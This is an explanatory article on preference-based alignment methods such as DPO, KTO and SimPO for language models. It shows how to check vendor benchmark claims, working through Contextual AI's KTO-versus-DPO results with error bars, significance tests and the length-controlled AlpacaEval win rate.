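# Checking companies' benchmark claims about preference-based alignment methods for language models

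## Preference-based alignment methods and how their results are reported

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model toward the answers that people, or other models used in place of people, prefer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. Much of that training uses judgements about which of two answers is better, because most requests have no single correct answer to copy.

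Companies develop many of these methods and publish much of the evidence for them. Contextual AI, for instance, announced that its method KTO matches or exceeds DPO, an older and widely used method. Such a company is a vendor, meaning that it reports results for a method, model or service in which it has a commercial interest. A vendor's figure may be sound, but interpreting it requires knowing roughly what the methods do to a model and what decisions are made between training the model and announcing a percentage.

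### Imitation, comparison and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good example answers and adjusts the model to assign those answers a higher probability. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the examples. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is very small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean the answer is more likely.

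SFT on preferred answers can also make rejected answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model only on the preferred answers from a public dataset of comparisons. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers rose too, although the model never saw them during training. Imitating the preferred answers had made their whole style more likely, including worse answers in that style.

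Preference-based methods train a model on comparisons between answers. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser). People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so pairs are often cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations.

To learn from pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

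$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A response's chance rises to 73% with a reward lead of 1 and to 95% with a lead of 3. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A reward model turns this assumption into a working scorer. Typically it is a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and its developers train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scorer as a stand-in for the human. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

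$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that scores highly only because the reward model was not trained on anything like it. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much any one update can change the model.

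OpenAI used these three steps to train its InstructGPT models. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), makes another vendor claim, that people preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Training on preferences directly

RLHF with PPO requires several models at once and fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

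$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

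Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. As before, a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs.

Take one pair with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Log-ratio |
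|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred ($y_w$) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected ($y_l$) | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The difference between the log-ratios is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474 (natural logarithm). Before training, when the two models were identical, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693. The weight of this pair in the next update has also dropped, from 0.5 to 0.378, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

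If the trained model had instead given −44 and −47, the ratios would be −2 and −7. The difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely than it was at the start. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points to this as a real risk of DPO, because the loss depends only on the difference.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is a single answer with a label, desirable or undesirable:

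$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio from DPO, $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which the software estimates roughly from mismatched prompts and answers in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies; both are 1 by default. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. If $z_0$ were 1 in the worked example, the preferred answer would have a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475 and the rejected one 1 − σ(0.4)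 = 0.401, each computed separately.

Most public datasets consist of pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split the pairs and labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. They rightly call this assumption naive, since an answer can lose to a better one and still be good.

SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keeps the pairs and drops the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

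The length of an answer in tokens is $|y|$, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token, and an answer does not score lower merely because it is longer. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, usually between 2 and 2.5, compared with 0.1 or less in DPO. If the preferred answer in the example above has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the averages are −0.80 and −1.075. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the term in brackets is −0.71 and the loss is 1.11. SimPO therefore still updates the model strongly on this pair, whereas DPO's updates had already begun to shrink.

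Two other methods often appear in comparisons. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, so widening the difference indefinitely does not keep lowering the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives IPO step by step. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss that shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the rejected one, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage.

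Developers still use these methods. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, as models whose developers used DPO or a close relative, but thinks most laboratories can get higher peak performance by other means. Lambert also thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, which is a reason for caution about headlines that credit the algorithm.

### From a training run to a headline

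The SimPO paper documents its steps unusually well, so one of its results can serve as a general example. Its authors work at universities and do not sell SimPO, but a vendor's result goes through the same steps.

Meng and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Meta did not fully disclose how it had trained the model, so the researchers could not tell whether it had been through SFT alone or complete RLHF.

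For training data, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and had the model write five answers to each. A small ranking model, PairRM, scored the answers without any human comparisons. The highest-scoring answer became $y_w$ and the lowest became $y_l$. The choice of scorer mattered considerably. When they later repeated this with a stronger scorer, the length-controlled win rate of their DPO model rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, without any change to DPO.

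Researchers must choose each method's settings by trial, above all the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The SimPO paper tests four learning rates for every method, along with three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. If every combination was tried, DPO had 12 from which to get its best score and SimPO had 48. SimPO has one more setting to tune, but that also gives it more chances at a good score. The paper reports the best result for each method it compares with SimPO.

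The test was AlpacaEval 2. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark as 805 fixed instructions, a fixed set of opponent answers and a judge. The benchmark's developers chose all three. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, produced both the opponent answers and the verdicts. The SimPO team chose the sampling temperature for its own models, a setting that controls how random their answers are. It tried five values on a DPO model, selected 0.9 and applied it to all methods.

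For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the opponent's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions, so a model tested against its own answers gets 50%. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO reached an LC win rate of 44.7% and DPO reached 40.3%.

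The abstract gives neither number. In it, Meng and colleagues put SimPO's advantage at up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, they put it at up to 7.5. SimPO's leads over DPO, calculated from their results, show where those figures come from.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
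| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

"Up to" refers to the largest lead in a column, and the two largest leads belong to different models. Quoting the raw win rate would have allowed a claim of 9.9 points, but the paper uses the stricter measure. It also reports results that are unfavourable to the method. An appendix shows that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training, 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO.

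### The margin of error of a win rate

A win rate from 805 prompts is an estimate, since another 805 prompts would have produced another number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from all the prompts that might have been in it. On that footing ordinary statistics applies. If $p$ is the measured win rate and $n$ the number of prompts, and each prompt counts simply as won or lost, the standard error is

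$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error, $SE$, is the typical distance between the measured score, $p$, and the score that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from $p - 1.96\,SE$ to $p + 1.96\,SE$. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score.

For a win rate of $p = 0.5$ on $n = 805$ prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/805) = 0.0176, or 1.76 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many prompts. Hong and colleagues report a similar standard error, 1.77 points, for the 50.63% win rate of Phi-2, a small model, on the first version of AlpacaEval after SFT and DPO. With SFT alone, the model scored 48.37%, so DPO's apparent gain of 2.3 points is smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error on either score.

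As Miller notes, the formula somewhat overstates the error when the judge gives fractional scores instead of plain wins and losses, because fractions vary less than zeros and ones. AlpacaEval 2 uses fractional scores. For SimPO's raw win rate of 40.5% on Llama-3-Instruct, the formula gives an error of 1.7 points, while Meng and colleagues report 1.4.

A claim that one method beats another depends on the difference between their scores, which has its own, larger error. If both scores have a standard error of 1.4 and we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0, and the 95% interval is ±3.9 points. SimPO's raw lead of 2.6 points on this model falls within that interval. Because both models answered the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt, which removes the variation in prompt difficulty that affects both. With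 a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, a value Miller uses for illustration, the interval shrinks to ±2.7, and the 2.6-point lead is still just inside it. The 9.9-point lead on Mistral-Instruct is far outside both intervals. Overall, then, SimPO's advantage on this test is not due to the chance choice of prompts, but the raw scores alone do not establish an advantage on the strongest of the four starting models.

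The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers for one trained model. It does not account for a consistent bias in the judge or for possible differences between training runs with the same settings.

### Claims about methods and claims about models

"This model wins 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2" is a claim about a particular model. Meng and colleagues released their models, so anyone with a suitable computer and access to the judge can check the claim without training anything, by generating the 805 answers again and comparing scores.

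"SimPO outperforms DPO" is a claim about two procedures. It means that SimPO produces a better model than DPO from the same starting model, with the same data and comparable effort. Retesting the released SimPO model does not settle this, and neither does testing a DPO model trained by the same team, because someone else might have got better results from DPO. DPO's results depend on how well someone trains it. In most papers, the inventors of the new method also train the comparison method, but they know their own method better and have every reason to tune it carefully. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, suspect that earlier researchers tuned the comparison methods too little and so reported weak results for them.

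A proper check takes many training runs. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, searching at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each of their three main set-ups. If they ran every combination, that is at least 24 training runs per method and 192 per set-up, before evaluation. Gorbatovski and colleagues work at a company, T-Tech, but the eight methods came from other groups. Authors count as vendors if they have a stake in the particular result, regardless of their employer.

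Even careful researchers can tune a competing method too little. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at a learning rate of 0.000005 and say its best rate is two to ten times DPO's. When Meng and colleagues trained KTO for their comparison, they tried rates no higher than 0.000001. They had taken advice from one of KTO's authors, and the recommendation may have been published after their runs. KTO scored 33.1% on Llama-3-Instruct, seven points behind DPO. The table doesn't show whether a higher rate would have closed that gap, and finding out would require training the model again.

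## A company's claim taken apart: KTO against DPO

In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Contextual AI's announcement of the method, Ethayarajh wrote that KTO "matches or exceeds (state-of-the-art) DPO performance without using preference data". The same page invites businesses that want a custom language model to contact the company's product team, so the claim is also a sales argument. The paper behind the claim has five authors, of whom two gave Stanford University as their affiliation, two gave Contextual AI and one gave both.

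That sentence claims that KTO produces a model at least as good as DPO does. It also claims that KTO spares companies the expense of preference pairs, because it learns from single labelled answers, which they already have or can collect cheaply. The paper adds a third claim, missing from the announcement, that a sufficiently good pretrained model can skip SFT and go straight to KTO. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and they need different tests.

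### The main experiment

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public sets of human preferences: Anthropic HH (on helpfulness and harmlessness), Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and OpenAssistant (conversations with an assistant). Every method used the same data, batch size and optimizer. For KTO, they split the *n* preference pairs into 2*n* single answers, so KTO and DPO were trained on the same text.

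GPT-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, compared each model's answer with the SFT target, the dataset answer that SFT would teach the model to imitate. It judged them on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Ethayarajh calls these targets the "human-preferred baseline" in the announcement, but according to the paper, the target was not necessarily the answer people had preferred, except in Anthropic HH. Weaker targets make a high win rate easier to reach, but for both KTO and DPO.

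When the researchers skipped SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models. The lead was significant at 7B and 30B (p < 0.01), even after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers test several differences at once. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The researchers call KTO "competitive" with DPO at all sizes when SFT comes first, which is the usual way to use DPO.

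KTO's clearest wins therefore come from the setting where DPO is weakest, which is training without SFT. There, DPO made the answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. A judge looking for conciseness would mark such answers down, and so would most users. The gap is real, but much of it may come from this one fault, which a developer can usually avoid by running SFT first.

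"Competitive" is also weaker than it sounds. Users who follow the instructions in Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library released with the method, sample 512 answers per model. With win rates near 50%, that gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points on the difference between two models, so the test would probably miss it if KTO were several points worse than DPO. To show that two methods match, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. The chart in the paper uses 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% ones and make the results look a little more certain than readers may assume.

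A tie with DPO on the smaller models also means little because DPO itself barely improves on its starting point at those sizes, which makes it easy to match. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared older methods on the same seven models and found that, up to 7B, training on preferences added almost nothing to SFT.

### A five-point lead on Mistral

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a newer model, on OpenAssistant alone. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the SFT targets at these rates:

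| Model | Win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before alignment | 0.525 ± 0.037 |
| DPO | 0.600 ± 0.037 |
| KTO | 0.652 ± 0.036 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 0.631 ± 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (the official version) | 0.621 ± 0.031 |

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so the standard errors are 0.036/1.645 = 0.0219 for KTO and 0.037/1.645 = 0.0225 for DPO. If we treat the two results as independent, the lead divided by its standard error is

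$$z = \frac{0.652 - 0.600}{\sqrt{0.0219^2 + 0.0225^2}} = \frac{0.052}{0.0314} \approx 1.66$$

This corresponds to p ≈ 0.10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten. The p-value is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the authors acknowledge in an appendix that the difference is not significant when GPT-4 is the judge.

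The individual verdicts might settle the matter without any new prompts. The widths of the intervals imply about 475 judged prompts per model, on which KTO won roughly 25 more than DPO. If both models answered the same prompts, then those that both won, or both lost, contain no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of prompts that only KTO won and $c$ is the number that only DPO won. If the two models' results were unrelated, $b$ and $c$ would be about 124 and 99, and $z$ would be 1.67, about the same as before. But the models share a starting point and training data, so they probably succeed and fail on many of the same prompts. The published totals would also fit models that differed on only 125 prompts, split 75 to 50, in which case the same 25-win lead would give $z$ = 2.24 and p ≈ 0.03.

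KTO had a larger lead in human judgements. The researchers drew 256 prompts from the OpenAssistant test set and had workers at an outside annotation service choose between each model's answer and the SFT target. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model. KTO's answer was preferred to the SFT target in 156 of them (72.9%) and DPO's in 133 (62.1%). That difference is significant at the 0.05 level even when the samples are treated as independent.

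This is some of the best evidence in the paper for the quality claim because it does not depend on a language model's judgments, but it covers only one model size, one dataset and one trained model per method. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 57% and 52% of the time, given how often the workers and GPT-4 each favoured the model, so the agreement is above chance but modest.

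### The jump in mathematics scores

The paper's most striking result comes from a different experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues took Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on example conversations, and trained one copy with DPO and another with KTO. Both runs made a single pass through the UltraFeedback data. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the DPO model scored 40.0 and the KTO model 53.5.

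| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
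| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

Every GSM8K score here is a multiple of 0.5, as are the scores of the five other methods and variants in the full table. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score on the whole set could round to any decimal. Each score would have about a one-in-five chance of rounding to a multiple of 0.5, and all nine would do so about once in two million times. On a test of 200 questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.5 because each question is worth half a point.

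*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also worked on KTO, supports the same conclusion. Its GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5. It largely follows the test setup of Tülu 2, a model family described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), and its settings match those listed in the KTO table. An earlier paper on the Tülu models, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), describes a test suite that draws a random sample of 200 GSM8K questions, which would produce scores in multiples of 0.5. This evidence is circumstantial because the KTO paper never states how many questions it used, but no other explanation fits as well.

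Scores of 40.0% and 53.5% on 200 questions mean 80 and 107 correct answers. The 95% interval for the 13.5-point gain is about ±9.7 points, so the true gain could be from 4 to 23 points. Chance in which questions were chosen is unlikely to explain the whole gain (p ≈ 0.006), though the exact p-value is not very reliable. With all 1,319 questions, the interval would have been ±3.8 points.

The interval also doesn't cover differences in how someone trains or tests the DPO model. Muennighoff and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 28.0 for the released Zephyr-β, which its developers had also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. That is 12 points below the DPO model in the KTO paper, a gap almost as large as KTO's advantage. Longer training or different sampling settings might account for it. To their credit, the KTO team trained a stronger DPO model and compared KTO with that, when quoting the Zephyr-β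 score for DPO would have nearly doubled their gain.

The scoring rule may also matter. *Camels in a Changing Climate* explains that the Tülu 2 setup takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that solves the problem and then keeps writing can lose the point by mentioning another number. If the KTO team used this rule, some of the gain could come from differences in when the models stopped writing. Reading the responses would show whether that happened.

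Results on the other tests are more mixed. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, KTO's lead of 0.8 points is about one problem. On TydiQA, KTO trails DPO by 5.3 points, and that result appears only in the appendix. The main table also leaves out AlpacaEval 2, where KTO does well, so the authors did not simply drop the unfavourable test. Even so, readers of the main table see KTO win every column. GSM8K alone accounts for 2.25 points of KTO's 3.8-point lead in the six-test average.

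### One learning rate for every method

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran all methods at DPO's default learning rate, even though KTO works best at a higher one. In the revised code library, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a sample command for a simplified KTO uses the recommended learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the rate the Tülu 2 developers used to train their DPO models.

The shared setting probably put KTO, the vendor's method, at a disadvantage, which makes its wins somewhat more impressive and its ties harder to interpret. With a better learning rate, KTO might have beaten DPO where the paper reports a tie. But the researchers did not run a separate search for DPO either. They took its learning rate and optimizer from the original DPO work, which used other data and mostly smaller models. Using identical settings removes one source of bias but does not show how well each method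 can perform at its best.

KTO also has two weights that DPO lacks, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, and the KTO paper reports good values for them found by experiment. On the three combined datasets, a 4:3 balance between desirable and undesirable examples worked best when one kind was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the best balance was 1:1. A company that adopts KTO may have to repeat that search on its own data.

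### When KTO should do better, and when DPO should

It is surprising that KTO keeps up at all, since a label on one answer contains less information than a comparison of two. The authors' explanation starts from how much each example moves the model. With $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$, the distance of an answer's reward from the reference point, an example's weight in a KTO update is proportional to

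$$\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$$

This is 0.25 when $u = 0$ and only 0.018 when $u$ is 4 or −4. KTO therefore almost ignores an answer whose label strongly contradicts how the model currently scores it, while DPO does the reverse. KTO's behaviour is useful if the label is a mistake, but if the label is right and the example is merely hard, KTO may fail to learn from it, a risk the authors acknowledge.

They also prove that when annotators disagree, the ideal DPO solution can favour the minority's answer, while the ideal KTO solution, with equal weights, always produces the majority's. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, so B stays likelier if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1. The proof concerns perfect solutions to the two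 training problems, which real training runs may not reach.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore expect DPO to work better when preference data has little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better when it has more of both. The announcement leaves this advice out. *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, also states that no loss in this family is best in every setting. A later study in which DPO beats KTO on carefully cleaned pairs would contradict the announcement's slogan but agree with the paper.

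### Does KTO make the data cheaper?

The phrase "without using preference data" describes what KTO requires, but in the main experiment, every desirable or undesirable label came from a preference pair that the researchers had split. They saw the problem and asked whether KTO might still benefit from the pairing.

The authors discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten undesirable answers. To compensate, they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which gave the remaining desirable answers slightly more total weight than the undesirable ones. The KTO model still outperformed the DPO model. On Mistral-7B they kept one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. This version of KTO had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO, and the authors write that it still outperforms DPO. But the 3.1-point difference has a standard error of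 about 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3). The result does support the claim that KTO lost little, if anything, when it had no pairs to learn from.

These experiments show that KTO can work with unpaired and unbalanced examples, but none of them uses the kind of data that makes the method commercially attractive. In the announcement, Ethayarajh writes that every company has customer interactions that it can mark as desirable or undesirable, for instance by whether a sale followed. A customer may decline to buy because of the price, however good the answer was, so such labels could be far noisier than an annotator's choice between two texts. The "Future Work" section of an earlier version of the paper leaves open whether signals such as a completed sale can become KTO data. The experiments also do not measure what either type of data costs to collect.

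The cost claim can therefore hold even if KTO is slightly worse than DPO on the same pairs. A company with a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no comparisons may reasonably accept a small loss of quality. Most retraining studies split existing pairs, as this one did, so they provide much more evidence about the quality claim than about the cost claim.

### Can a developer skip SFT?

The evidence for skipping SFT comes mainly from Llama 13B and 30B. At these sizes, models trained with KTO alone were competitive with models that had SFT first, which was not true of any other method in the experiment. KTO without SFT also kept answers about as long as the SFT model's, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest is part of the reason.

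The KTO paper limits the claim to pretrained models that are "sufficiently good". Its experiment covers only two models from one family, which is narrow evidence and gives only a rough idea of where that limit lies. "Competitive" again means that the test found no clear difference. Checking the claim requires starting from a model that has had no SFT, so a comparison that starts from an instruction-tuned model, like one in the SimPO paper, cannot test it.

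### What Contextual AI released

Outsiders can check much of this because the company published its code and, according to its announcement, 56 trained models, made by aligning seven sizes of model with eight methods each. The table in the code library, though, lists ten versions of each size, including DPO and KTO with and without SFT. The short description published with the weights for *archangel dpo llama30b*, for example, gives the training data and the prompt format. A tester has to copy that format because a model can perform badly when its prompts look different from those in training. Contextual AI also states that it trained every model on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a university group could afford to repeat at least the smaller runs.

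Researchers can use the released models to repeat the Llama and Pythia comparisons with a newer judge model or human judges, without retraining. The models are less useful for checking the mathematics result, which came from Zephyr models outside that suite. The original library's instructions cover the GPT-4 comparison but not GSM8K. The instructions in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* include GSM8K through a general testing program called LMEval, but its prompts and answer extraction may differ from those that produced the 53.5 score.

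## How benchmarks turn judgements into a score

KTO's 65.2% win rate on Mistral-7B and SimPO's 44.7% on Llama-3 do not show which method is better, because the opponent answers differed and only SimPO's figure is corrected for length. Many published scores for preference-based methods come from four public tests (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and the Arena leaderboard), which all calculate scores differently.

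### MT-Bench: an average of grades

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In the usual version of the test, GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's reply. The MT-Bench score is the average of these 160 grades.

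Grading is simple, but it can miss small differences in quality, since two answers may both get an 8 even if one is slightly better. Zheng and colleagues also expect grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, so a 7.5 from one judge may not indicate the same quality as a 7.5 from another.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how well such tests tell models apart. They counted the pairs among 20 well-known models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 83.2%, and their own test, Arena-Hard, 87.4%. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama-2-70B. Two copies of one model trained with different methods are usually much closer in quality, so MT-Bench is a poor way to choose between DPO and KTO.

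### AlpacaEval 2 and its correction for length

AlpacaEval 2 shows the judge each pair of answers in random order, so neither model consistently benefits from its position. But the raw win rate, which averages the judge's probabilities over the 805 instructions, does not correct for any preference the judge has for longer answers.

Judges tend to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then comparing the results with its ordinary answers. The concise answers had a raw win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had one of 64.3%. A training method that only makes answers longer could therefore look like an improvement.

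The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{std}(\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the model that wrote the opponent answers, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term represents the general difference in quality. The length term depends on how much longer the tested model's answer is, measured in standard deviations, and tanh levels off, so huge differences count little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$.

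After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Contextual AI's own entry shows how answer length can affect a score. In March 2024 the AlpacaEval leaderboard included a Mistral model that the company had trained with KTO. The model's answers averaged 2,521 characters, compared with 2,049 for its opponent's. Controlling for length lowered its win rate from 33.2% to 29.7%.

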